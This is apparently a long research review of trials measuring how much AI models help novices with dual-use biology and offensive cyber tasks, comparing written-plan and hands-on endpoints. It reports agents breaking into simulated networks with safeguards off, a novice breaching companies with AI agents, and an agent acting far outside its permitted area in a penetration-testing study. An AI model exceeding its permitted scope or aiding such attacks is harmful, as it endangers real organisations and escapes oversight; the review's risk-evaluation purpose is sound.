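Hong and colleagues examined the transcripts in their original paper. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with molecular cloning, which required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials. The models often got both wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet-only arm, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. This helps explain why AI seemed to help most with cell culture and not at all with a task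 that begins with reading sequences. Instructions for growing common cells are much the same everywhere, but the cloning task needed an answer specific to the DNA in that laboratory.

Evidence from records is weaker than the trial's main comparison in one respect, because the researchers randomly assigned access to a model but not the quality of the advice participants received. Participants who got good advice may have asked better questions, and may also have been better at laboratory work. The records are also less informative about the internet-only arm, because a search history shows which pages someone looked for but not which sentence misled them.

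### Wrong choices in the DNA assembly task

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, examined the first part of the cloning task more closely. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose which of 17 pieces of DNA would form each plasmid and pick a suitable method for joining them. The sequences alone were enough to work out the answer. The researchers focused on this decision because every later step depended on it, because they expected a model with enough context to get it right, and because they could check the outcome in participants' notebooks.

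The original analysis made requesting the correct materials look easy, because it counted 56 of the 60 assisted participants who requested any materials as having done so. Only 12 of those 56 went on to make both plasmids, so the other 44 appeared to have had the right materials and failed at the lab work. Lack of practical experience therefore looked like the main obstacle.

A request counted as correct if it included the right pieces, even if it also included others. Many participants asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. The laboratory supplied the materials, so participants had little reason not to ask for extras. Someone who requested half the pieces in the bank could have counted as correct without knowing which ones to use.

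Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used each person's notebook to recode the step by what that person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

| Stage | Assisted participants who reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the assisted arm | 77 | – |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a method that would work | 29 | 4 |
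| Made both plasmids correctly | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 used a combination or method that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable design but did not get a correct result from it. The original analysis had found four of those 31 design errors, and the other 27 were among the 44 apparent failures at the bench. The recoding does not change the trial's result for the task, because the number of successes came from sequencing the finished plasmids.

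Bad advice from a model may not explain all 31 design errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, but a participant could also have chosen a design without asking, or disregarded a correct answer. The 17 later failures could be due to clumsiness, but a model might also have given someone the right design and then the wrong instructions for carrying it out, or the person might have reached the right design too late to finish.

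Coding only the last attempt can also misclassify failures. Suppose someone chose the right pieces, made a mistake carrying out the experiment, concluded that the pieces were wrong and switched to others. The recoding would count this as a design error, although the first failure was in execution. People who succeeded had no reason to switch, so if many of those who failed did, the figures overstate how well participants did once they had a workable design. A history of every attempt would show how often this happened.

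### How many would have succeeded with correct advice

Of the 29 participants with a workable design, 12 (41 percent) succeeded at the bench. Under the original coding, the equivalent figure was 12 of 56 (21 percent), so the recoding nearly doubles the apparent success rate. With only 29 people, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 26 to 59 percent.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the design errors might have cost. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and had then succeeded at the same rate, the expected number of successes would be

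60 × 12/29 ≈ 25.

In the assisted arm, 12 of 77 people (16 percent) succeeded at cloning, compared with 14 of 76 (18 percent) in the internet-only arm, for a risk ratio of 0.85. If 25 people in the assisted arm (32 percent) had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been about 1.8, and the difference would have been statistically significant on the trial's one-sided test.

The estimate of 25 is probably too high, because it assumes that the 31 people with an unworkable design were as good at laboratory work as the 29 with a workable one. Choosing correctly took care and sometimes required noticing that a model was wrong, and people who did this may also have been better at laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found something similar in cell culture. The odds of success were 1.9 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a participant's reasoning test score, which would raise an even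 chance of success to about 66 percent. If reasoning ability also helped with cloning, the 29 were not a representative sample.

If r is the rate at which the 31 would have succeeded with a correct design, the expected total is 12 + 31r. At r = 41 percent, the total is 25. At half the success rate of the 29, it is about 18, which is still more than in the internet-only arm but well short of a significant difference. The assisted arm would have matched the internet-only arm at an r of about 7 percent. Design errors therefore probably hid some benefit, but the records cannot show how much.

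However, correct advice in the first week would have left more time for repeated attempts, and some of the 17 people who never requested materials for this task might have started if the model had given them a clear plan. Thirteen people in the assisted arm fell short of full attendance, so at least four of those 17 stayed for nearly all of the trial.

Even 32 percent would have been far below the 85.5 percent that the researchers had assumed for cloning with AI when they planned the trial. Four assisted participants completed all three core tasks, which was the primary endpoint. Only 14 produced enough virus, so even if better advice had helped everyone in the arm succeed at cloning, that number could have risen to at most 14, unless the time saved on cloning had helped them with the other tasks.

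### Newer models and badly worded prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026 to see whether the same problems would arise today. The older models recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, while the newer ones got both right. They report that the 2026 models no longer make several of the older models' consequential mistakes. The older models also handled low-quality prompts much worse.

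The finding about prompts may matter more for novices than the improvement in accuracy. All participants had practised writing prompts and dealing with invented answers during their four hours of training, but on general examples rather than the study's tasks. A novice who does not know that the full sequences matter may leave them out, and a model that requests them, or infers what is missing, is more useful than one that guesses. Some of the failures in 2025 probably happened because inexperienced users were working with models that depended on good prompts.

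Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is reasonable for the design stage of the cloning task, where newer models should leave fewer people with an unworkable plan, but how many more would finish is much less certain. A new answer to an old question still tests only the model. The researchers also chose a decision on which they expected models to do well, so progress there may not extend to problems that a participant can see but cannot easily describe. Even if successes at cloning rose from 12 to 25, a new trial of the same size would have only about an even chance of finding a significant difference.

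Broader tests give some support to the idea that models have improved on the tasks that matter. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. But benchmarks for laboratory planning still don't test hands-on work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests cloning plans in a simulator, and notes that this does not directly measure whether models improve experimental results. The simulator also reports only the first error that would block a plan, so it cannot show whether the later steps would have worked. The participants' records have the same gap, because they cannot show whether people who assembled the wrong pieces could have assembled the right ones.

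Models may still be worse at deciding what to do after a failed experiment than at choosing materials. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a decision point and asked for the next step. The best two of five agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. A novice is unlikely to be able to give such a hint. But these were professional research decisions, and the criteria rewarded agreement with what the laboratory had done, which may not have been the only good choice. Beginners' problems, such as a spoiled cell culture, are more familiar, so the score probably understates how well current models could help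 them.

Active Site has a new novice study under way in 2026. It expects to collect chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and measures for each task, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a project description from a research training programme. One proposed project would use these records to estimate how the same participants would have done with a different model, then check the estimates against real outcomes that the researchers had held back. Such checks are essential because an estimate like the 25 successes above otherwise depends entirely on its assumptions. If the method works, researchers could update an old trial's results for each new model without bringing the participants back to the laboratory.

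### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that after the trial was published, some people thought it confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge in complex biological work, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. If the first group is right, an untrained person will struggle even with an excellent model.

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues argued against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They say the term covers too many different things, including muscle memory, judgement that an expert could write down but usually has not, and knowledge held by a group whose members coordinate their expertise. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but consider basic laboratory skills a weak one, since training materials are widely available, people can become competent within weeks and many protocols tolerate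 a fair amount of error.

Their examples include the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples make it hard to argue that only a gifted few can do laboratory work. They are weaker evidence about people working alone, because students usually have teachers, and amateurs who fail at home rarely publicise it. A count of graduates also doesn't show how many people could have learned the same skills in eight weeks without help.

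The trial's participants had no teachers, and their results for basic skills fit Jia and colleagues' estimates well. The estimate for learning manual techniques without supervision is weeks, but half of the internet-only arm passed the liquid-measuring task in about three days. The estimate for running a whole protocol is weeks to months, and half of that arm had succeeded at cell culture after 45 days. Everyone in Anthropic's 2024 pilot also did well on basic protocols. However, about a fifth of the trial's participants never passed the liquid-measuring task, despite having eight weeks and as many attempts as they could fit in.

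The opposing case rests mainly on the fact that models that outperformed experts on written tests did not help more novices complete the core tasks, and that few people succeeded in either arm. Participants' high ratings for YouTube also fit this reading. Active Site thinks the low success rates probably reflect the difficulty of the tasks, the short time and participants' lack of laboratory experience. Only the lack of experience is about tacit knowledge, and low success in both arms would also be expected if neither the internet nor the models had given most people correct information.

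In the cloning task, the records support this second explanation for a large share of the failures. Nearly twice as many people failed with an unworkable design (31) as with a workable one (17), and the design problem had an answer that anyone could write down. The original figure of 44 apparent bench failures was probably the best numerical evidence for a strong tacit barrier, but more than half of those 44 no longer count as bench failures.

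In the assisted arm, 17 of the 29 people with a workable design did not make both plasmids, so correct written advice was not enough for them in the time they had. But 22 people in that arm made at least one plasmid that was correct or nearly so, and most of them were presumably among the 29. If so, many of the 17 could do much of the practical work but could not repeat it accurately enough to meet the standard for both plasmids.

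The virus production results give more support to the view that there is a strong barrier. Of the 95 participants across both arms who had learned to grow cells, only 23 produced enough virus, even though the researchers had given them the necessary DNA. Poor technique is a plausible cause, but so are wrong choices of materials and lack of time. The recoding of the cloning task is a reason not to guess at the cause, and someone would need to go through the virus production notebooks in the same way to find it.

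The answer also depends partly on how tacit knowledge is defined. An experienced biologist would probably have noticed that a model had recommended the wrong DNA. If that judgement counts as tacit knowledge, many of the 31 failed for lack of it. But an expert could write this judgement down, and participants wouldn't need it if the model gave the right answer. For predicting the effect of better models, it makes more sense to count these cases as failures of advice.

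The reanalysis came out nine days after Jia and colleagues' article. Both came from SecureBio and share an author, Nelly Mak, so SecureBio had a position in the dispute before it published the new figures. RAND's involvement partly offsets this. The central finding also leaves less room for opinion than a judgement about why people failed, because it concerns which pieces of DNA they wrote down in their notebooks. A second group coding the same notebooks without knowing who had succeeded would settle most remaining doubts about the count.

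Automation could eventually weaken whatever barrier the need for practical skill still presents. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request needs less practical expertise, but other people still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its materials, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. Turner notes that the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and did not show that a novice could use such a system for dangerous work.

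## Trials of tasks carried out on a computer

Some dangerous work can be done entirely on a computer. When a participant writes a program or breaks into a practice network, researchers can check immediately whether it worked, without asking an expert to estimate whether it would. Trials of such tasks fall between grading a written plan and observing laboratory work, because participants carry out the task but do so only on a computer.

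### Biology problems

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to solve on a computer ("in silico"). Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47 people, who all had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Participants with AI access could choose among several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

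| Task set | What participants submitted | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Every correct statement in a list | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Every correct statement in a list | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Every correct statement in a list | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | One choice from a list | 28 | 1.5 hours |
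| World Class Biology | Short answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short answers | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Code and designs | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The first six sets, which contain 206 of the 210 tasks, measure answers. Only the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark clearly measures working output, such as a program that controls a simulated laboratory robot. Zhang and colleagues group Long-Form Virology with the coding tasks, but it was scored against a rubric, so its endpoint is closer to that of a written-protocol trial.

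The study's main result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (an odds ratio, equivalent to a risk ratio of about 3.4), therefore mostly reflects how well people answered questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the average score was 0.277 out of 1 with AI and 0.051 without it. Results were more uneven on tasks that required working output. The average score for designing DNA fragments was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 with only the internet. The AI arm also did better at programming the robot, but nobody in either arm scored on the third task.

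On Long-Form Virology, the internet-only arm scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534), though the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because they gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the models' value in the other tasks may have come from finding the right information, though one task with about 15 participants is weak evidence for that.

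Assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the tests of virology and human pathogens. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore have come from the extra time.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, nearly twice the 0.253 average of novices with models. Participants could have matched the best model's score by submitting its answers, but they didn't know which model to trust. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers.

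Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was the clearest exception. Assisted novices scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model may be especially useful on open-ended problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early because a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the exception may not be real.

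As in the written-plan trials, assisted participants may have copied answers without understanding them. They also judged their own accuracy poorly, since answers they gave with 100 percent confidence scored only about 0.45 on average.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the figure of 4.16 with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant uplift. It suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. This is plausible, since even the risk ratio of 3.4 is above 2.62, the upper end of the confidence interval for the laboratory trial's main result. But the participants and the difficulty of the tasks also differed, so the difference between digital and laboratory work may not explain the whole gap.

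### Hacking exercises

Cybersecurity researchers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants try to break into a practice system. They prove that they got in by finding the flag, a piece of text hidden inside.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early uplift study of 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that expertise (novices). Everyone spent an hour on one exercise without an AI model, then an hour on a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, the novices completed 22 percent more stages and the experts 6 percent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished either exercise. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice may explain some of the novices' gain. Randomising the order would have avoided this.

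RAND ran a larger, randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three multi-stage simulated attacks. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI (a floor effect). On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for more technical participants, but the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

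A small trial could easily fail to confirm a gain of 18 points, which would be large enough to matter. For example, if each arm had 40 novices and AI raised the true completion rate from 20 to 38 percent (these numbers are invented), the difference would be statistically significant only a little over 40 percent of the time.

Scoring each stage separately showed that novices gained most from AI on the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed which kinds of people finished.

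The chatbots in RAND's trial still had safeguards. Half of the people using them encountered refusals, and 40 percent of those people had to follow up at least three times. In the biology study, by contrast, about 90 percent of assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure is doubtful because it comes from automated sorting of participants' written comments, which also recorded model refusals for 22 percent of internet-only participants, who had no model.

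By April 2026, AI could easily solve RAND's exercises. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts containing no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is probably right for these exercises, though no novices took part in the retest. The improvement came from the setup as well as the models, because participants in 2025 had a chatbot to advise them, whereas the agent could carry out the attack itself.

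Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested how access to an AI agent affects people's performance in penetration testing (breaking into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses). They paired 40 participants with similar experience of this work. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours on identical practice networks. Participants reported any weaknesses they found, rather than searching for a flag, and experts gave each confirmed finding 1 to 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

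| Outcome | People with the agent | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Median actions outside the permitted area | 5.5 | 0 | 73 |

Participants with the agent did better than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score, 158, came from someone without AI. The agent alone scored more points than the average person using it, because it found many weaknesses in the outer part of the network. But it never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people using it did. Total scores alone would not have shown that people helped the agent reach the internal network.

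Competitions involve more people, but teams choose whether to use AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 teams were human-only. Experienced teams using AI were more productive than human-only teams, but less-skilled teams did worse. This is the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. Differences between the teams that chose AI and those that did not could explain the contest result.

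Skill with AI may matter as much as knowledge of security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes another competition, in which people with little hacking experience but a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while those with moderate hacking experience and little AI experience solved few challenges. A trial that defines novices only by their knowledge of security or biology could therefore group together people who would benefit very differently from the same model.

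### What automatic checking changes

A flag is either correct or incorrect, so no expert has to grade it, and the result cannot depend on how well a participant writes. Software can record when each person reaches each stage, and researchers can repeat the exercise whenever a new model comes out, as RAND did within months.

Participants can plan and carry out a task in the same session. If researchers record the original plan, the first attempt, the error message and the correction, they can score each person's plan and result separately. On a computer, participants often learn within seconds whether an attempt worked and can paste the error message into the model, so someone with a poor first plan can still succeed by trial and error. Participants in a laboratory may wait days for a result, and those in a written-protocol trial never find out whether their plan works.

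Automatic checks are useful only if passing them means that the task was done properly. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing insecure software, has a scoring rule designed for this problem. One score, F, measures whether the program passes the tests that participants can see, and another, S, measures whether the security weakness is gone. The overall score is their product:

E = F × S.

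A "fake fix" that passes every visible test but leaves the weakness in place scores zero. Researchers who checked only the visible tests would count it as a success and could mistake an increase in fake fixes for uplift.

Researchers also have to reset the system after every attempt. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another had made on the same target. In a human trial, progress left on the system could give one participant credit for someone else's work.

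Some goals are too open-ended to score with a flag. Yu and colleagues needed experts to judge how serious each weakness was, and two experts, scoring independently, agreed on 115 of 128 findings. This is good agreement, partly because the researchers had already confirmed each finding from recordings. The experts were judging the importance of something that had happened, which is easier than predicting whether a written plan would work.

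Understanding a program is also different from finding its weaknesses. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises a study of reverse engineering, in which people work out what a program does without its source code. Novices with AI reached expert-level comprehension, but detecting vulnerabilities was the worst use of AI because false alarms reduced performance and trust. A trial that tested only comprehension would have made AI look much more helpful.

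### From a test network to a real target

The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

Exercises like this one can be unrealistically easy because their designers deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) partly answers this objection by describing a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, though the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team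 was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

A real attacker has to avoid being noticed, but on a range without defenders, a model that sets off every alarm can score as well as one that sets off none. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want tests with people defending the system. Such tests would be more realistic, but their results would also depend on the defenders' skill, so trials with different defenders would be hard to compare. Automatic checking would still show objectively whether the attacker got in, but not whether a better defender would have stopped the attack.

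Researchers can make the technical part more realistic by testing models on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. Breaking into a product under test is still easier than breaking into an organisation that uses it, where staff may notice the attack and other defences may stop it.

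Some real organisations are no better protected than test networks. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an inexperienced attacker used AI agents to breach 14 companies. The case is strong evidence that a beginner using AI agents can breach some real targets. Measuring uplift would also require knowing how many companies the attacker tried and failed to breach, and how many of the 14 they could have breached without AI.

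## How far a written plan predicts hands-on success

Since 2025, trials that grade documents have reported much larger gains from AI than trials that observe people at work.

| Trial | Endpoint | Participants | Models | Result with AI and without | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plan | 12 teams of three | Two LLMs from 2023 | 3.30 and 3.52 out of 9 | Could miss a gain of less than about one point |
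| OpenAI, 2024 | Written answers on five stages | 50 PhD biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy higher by 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10 | Not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Acquisition plan | 8 to 10 per arm | Claude Opus 4 | 63% and 25% of marks | Wide gap, very small arms |
| AISI, 2025 | Virology protocol | Non-experts, number unpublished | Not named | Odds ratio of 4.7 for a feasible protocol | Confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9 |
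| Anthropic, 2026 | Virology protocol | 18 PhD biologists | Mythos Preview | 4.3 and about 11.6 critical failures | Significant, but only six people without AI |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Bacteria that make a protein | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 and 2 of 5 | Compatible with no effect |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Three laboratory tasks | 153 novices | Several from mid-2025 | 5.2% and 6.6% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
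| Aguirre and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated cyberattacks | 157 people | Chatbots from 2025 | Novices 18 points higher on the easiest attack | Generally not significant |

The trials differ in too many ways to show that AI helps people write about laboratory work but not do it. Participants in Anthropic's virology trial were PhD holders who had 16 hours and a 2026 model, while those in the trial by Hong and colleagues were novices who had 156 hours and 2025 models. The difference in models alone could explain much of the difference in results, because the two written-plan trials that used 2023 models found little or no benefit.

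Claude Opus 4 allows the closest comparison between written plans and laboratory work, because participants used it both to write acquisition plans in Anthropic's study and in the laboratory trial. Plan scores were two and a half times as high with the model, but laboratory completions did not rise. However, planning how to acquire a weapon has little in common with growing cells or assembling DNA.

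The trials also differed in scoring, since the written-plan trials mostly gave partial credit and the main endpoint of the laboratory trial was all or nothing. Anthropic's virology trial would not have shown uplift if it had counted only flawless protocols, and the laboratory trial would have favored AI if its main outcome had been partial progress. Some of the gap in the table therefore comes from comparing partial credit with complete success, and it would remain even if every participant in every trial had worked in a laboratory.

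The laboratory trial's cloning task shows a similar pattern, even though the people, models and time were the same for both endpoints. Participants with AI did better on the early endpoint, which required one nearly correct plasmid, but not on the later one, which required two correct plasmids. Chance could easily explain both differences.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have for decades used surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of waiting years for patients to die or recover, and the results can be badly misleading.

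The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991. Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. Researchers recruited patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, in most cases encainide or flecainide, and randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or switch to a placebo. Those two drugs improved the surrogate, irregular heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

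Fleming and DeMets (1996) discussed this and other failures in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. They argued that a measure can correlate with the outcome and still be a poor surrogate, because a treatment may also affect the outcome in ways that the measure does not pick up. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, had already proposed a strict condition for avoiding this. Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome. For an uplift trial, the condition would be

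P(success | plan quality, AI access) = P(success | plan quality).

In words, people with equally good plans must be equally likely to succeed at the bench, whether or not they have a model.

There is good reason to expect written plans to fail as a surrogate for hands-on success. Someone who writes a sound plan without AI probably knows some biology, which also helps in the laboratory, whereas someone who writes one with AI may have copied it. Suppose each arm has 100 people, ten of whom could write a sound plan unaided, and the model helps another 30 people in the assisted arm to write one. In each arm, five of the original ten then succeed in the laboratory, and nobody else does. The risk ratio is 4 on the written endpoint (40 sound plans against 10) but 1 on the hands-on endpoint (five successes in each arm). Plan quality would still correlate with success within both arms, so a researcher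 who checked only that correlation would wrongly accept plan quality as a surrogate.

Written plans can also understate uplift if the model helps more with hands-on work than with planning. Two people might start with equally poor plans, and the one with a model might find out much sooner why an experiment failed. A trial that ended with the plan would miss that benefit.

The participants' notebooks from the cloning task could provide a direct test of Prentice's condition. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 41 percent of the assisted participants who ended up with a workable design succeeded. In the internet-only arm, 14 people succeeded. If about 34 people in that arm had a workable design, their success rate was also 41 percent, which would be consistent with the condition. If only 20 did, their rate was 70 percent, and a workable design was a much stronger sign of success when the participant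 had chosen it without AI.

Medical statisticians also test surrogates by checking across many trials whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. Nobody can do this yet for uplift, because it requires a series of trials that measure both endpoints on the same task, and so far only one hands-on biology trial has had more than ten participants.

### Whether a flawed plan rules out success

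A sound plan is not enough for success, since most of the assisted participants with a workable cloning design still failed. But a sound plan may still be necessary. If it is, written-plan trials could rule out danger even though they could not establish it, and companies could skip the laboratory tests whenever the plans were bad.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) makes a similar argument about benchmarks. It treats a poor score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, and a high score as highly ambiguous. The inference from a poor score is reasonable for a model that does badly on basic questions, but less convincing for a person's written plan, because graders mark the plan once and people in a laboratory can change theirs.

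People can succeed at a hands-on task even if their first plan is flawed, as long as their final plan is sound. Participants in the laboratory trial could keep trying, and they got DNA sequencing results within 24 hours of sending a sample. Cell culture typically took them several attempts, yet more than half of each arm succeeded. A grader who had marked everyone's first protocol might have failed many of the people who later succeeded.

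*BenchBench-Cloning* acknowledges the same limitation in its test, which asks a model once for a cloning plan and scores the answer. In practice, scientists often go back to a model with questions about available materials or the results of a failed attempt, and the model can revise the plan.

Models can sometimes use error messages to fix a script that fails at first. *ABC-Bench* (2026), the paper on the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, describes three experiments in which a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The scripts often contained errors that stopped them from running, such as the wrong name for a piece of equipment. The model consistently corrected these errors in one revision after seeing the error message, and all three experiments produced the right DNA. The success rate was higher than in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model had not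 always checked its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory they continued until the script had no such errors left. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30 percent, but they show that a first draft that cannot run may need only a few minutes of correction to work.

Those errors were easy to fix because the software reported what was wrong. Biological experiments usually give vaguer feedback, such as dead cells. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a harder case. GPT-5 proposed changes to a cloning procedure, scientists tested them and uploaded the data, and the model proposed further changes. After several rounds, the procedure yielded 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. However, trained scientists did the experiments, and the model started from a protocol that already worked.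 A change in yield is much easier to interpret than a complete failure that might have a dozen causes.

How much a flawed plan matters depends on how quickly its user gets results and how well they can interpret them. Suppose a protocol contains four fatal errors, about the average for biologists using Mythos Preview, and each failed attempt gives the user a chance to find one of them. Someone who always identifies the error will succeed on the fifth attempt. Someone who identifies it a quarter of the time will need 17 attempts on average. Those 17 attempts take under three weeks if each lasts a day, but about eight months if each lasts two weeks, which is far longer than any uplift trial so far.

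AI could greatly improve the chance of identifying an error. AISI found that the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than human experts on its troubleshooting questions, and that in mid-2025 models began to outperform experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory problems. A written-plan trial gives participants nothing to troubleshoot, so it leaves out the kind of help models may be best at giving. It is uncertain whether novices can describe their problems well enough to get that help, since many participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

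Some errors prevent a second attempt, for example by using up a person's money or materials, causing an accident or attracting attention. A fatal flaw in a plan for a whole attack is therefore stronger evidence of failure than one in a protocol that someone can repeat in private. Even so, if nobody in a trial writes a sound plan in 16 hours, the trial shows only that the task is hard to plan in that time.

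### How each endpoint can mislead

Written plans can make people look more capable than they are, partly because some of the text may be copied. Ho and Berg point out that text-based trials also miss the physical side of tacit knowledge. A plan can mention a well-equipped laboratory in one line, but virologists consider such laboratories expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may put too much weight on these barriers, partly because many people already have access to suitable facilities.

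Written plans can also make people look less capable than they are. Participants cannot test an idea and drop it if it fails, and a grader may mark down a skilled person for leaving out something obvious.

Hands-on trials have their own biases. According to Ho and Berg, they may exaggerate the danger if the proxy task is too simple, or if the researchers provide infrastructure that an attacker would struggle to get. They may understate it because a real attempt could last much longer than a trial, and attackers would probably be more determined than participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that incentives can dramatically affect performance. Paying participants for success might bring their effort closer to an attacker's, but it would also give them a reason to break the rules, for instance by using a chatbot at home.

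Many of these biases affect how many people succeed, but not necessarily how much AI helps them. A stocked laboratory makes success more likely in both arms and may leave the ratio of their success rates unchanged. The uplift estimate is biased only if something affects one arm more than the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a participant who contaminates a shared laboratory hood and spoils the samples of whoever uses it next. Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms, which helped keep them from sharing information but also meant that a contaminated hood would have harmed only one arm. There is no sign that this happened, but written-plan trials do not have this risk.

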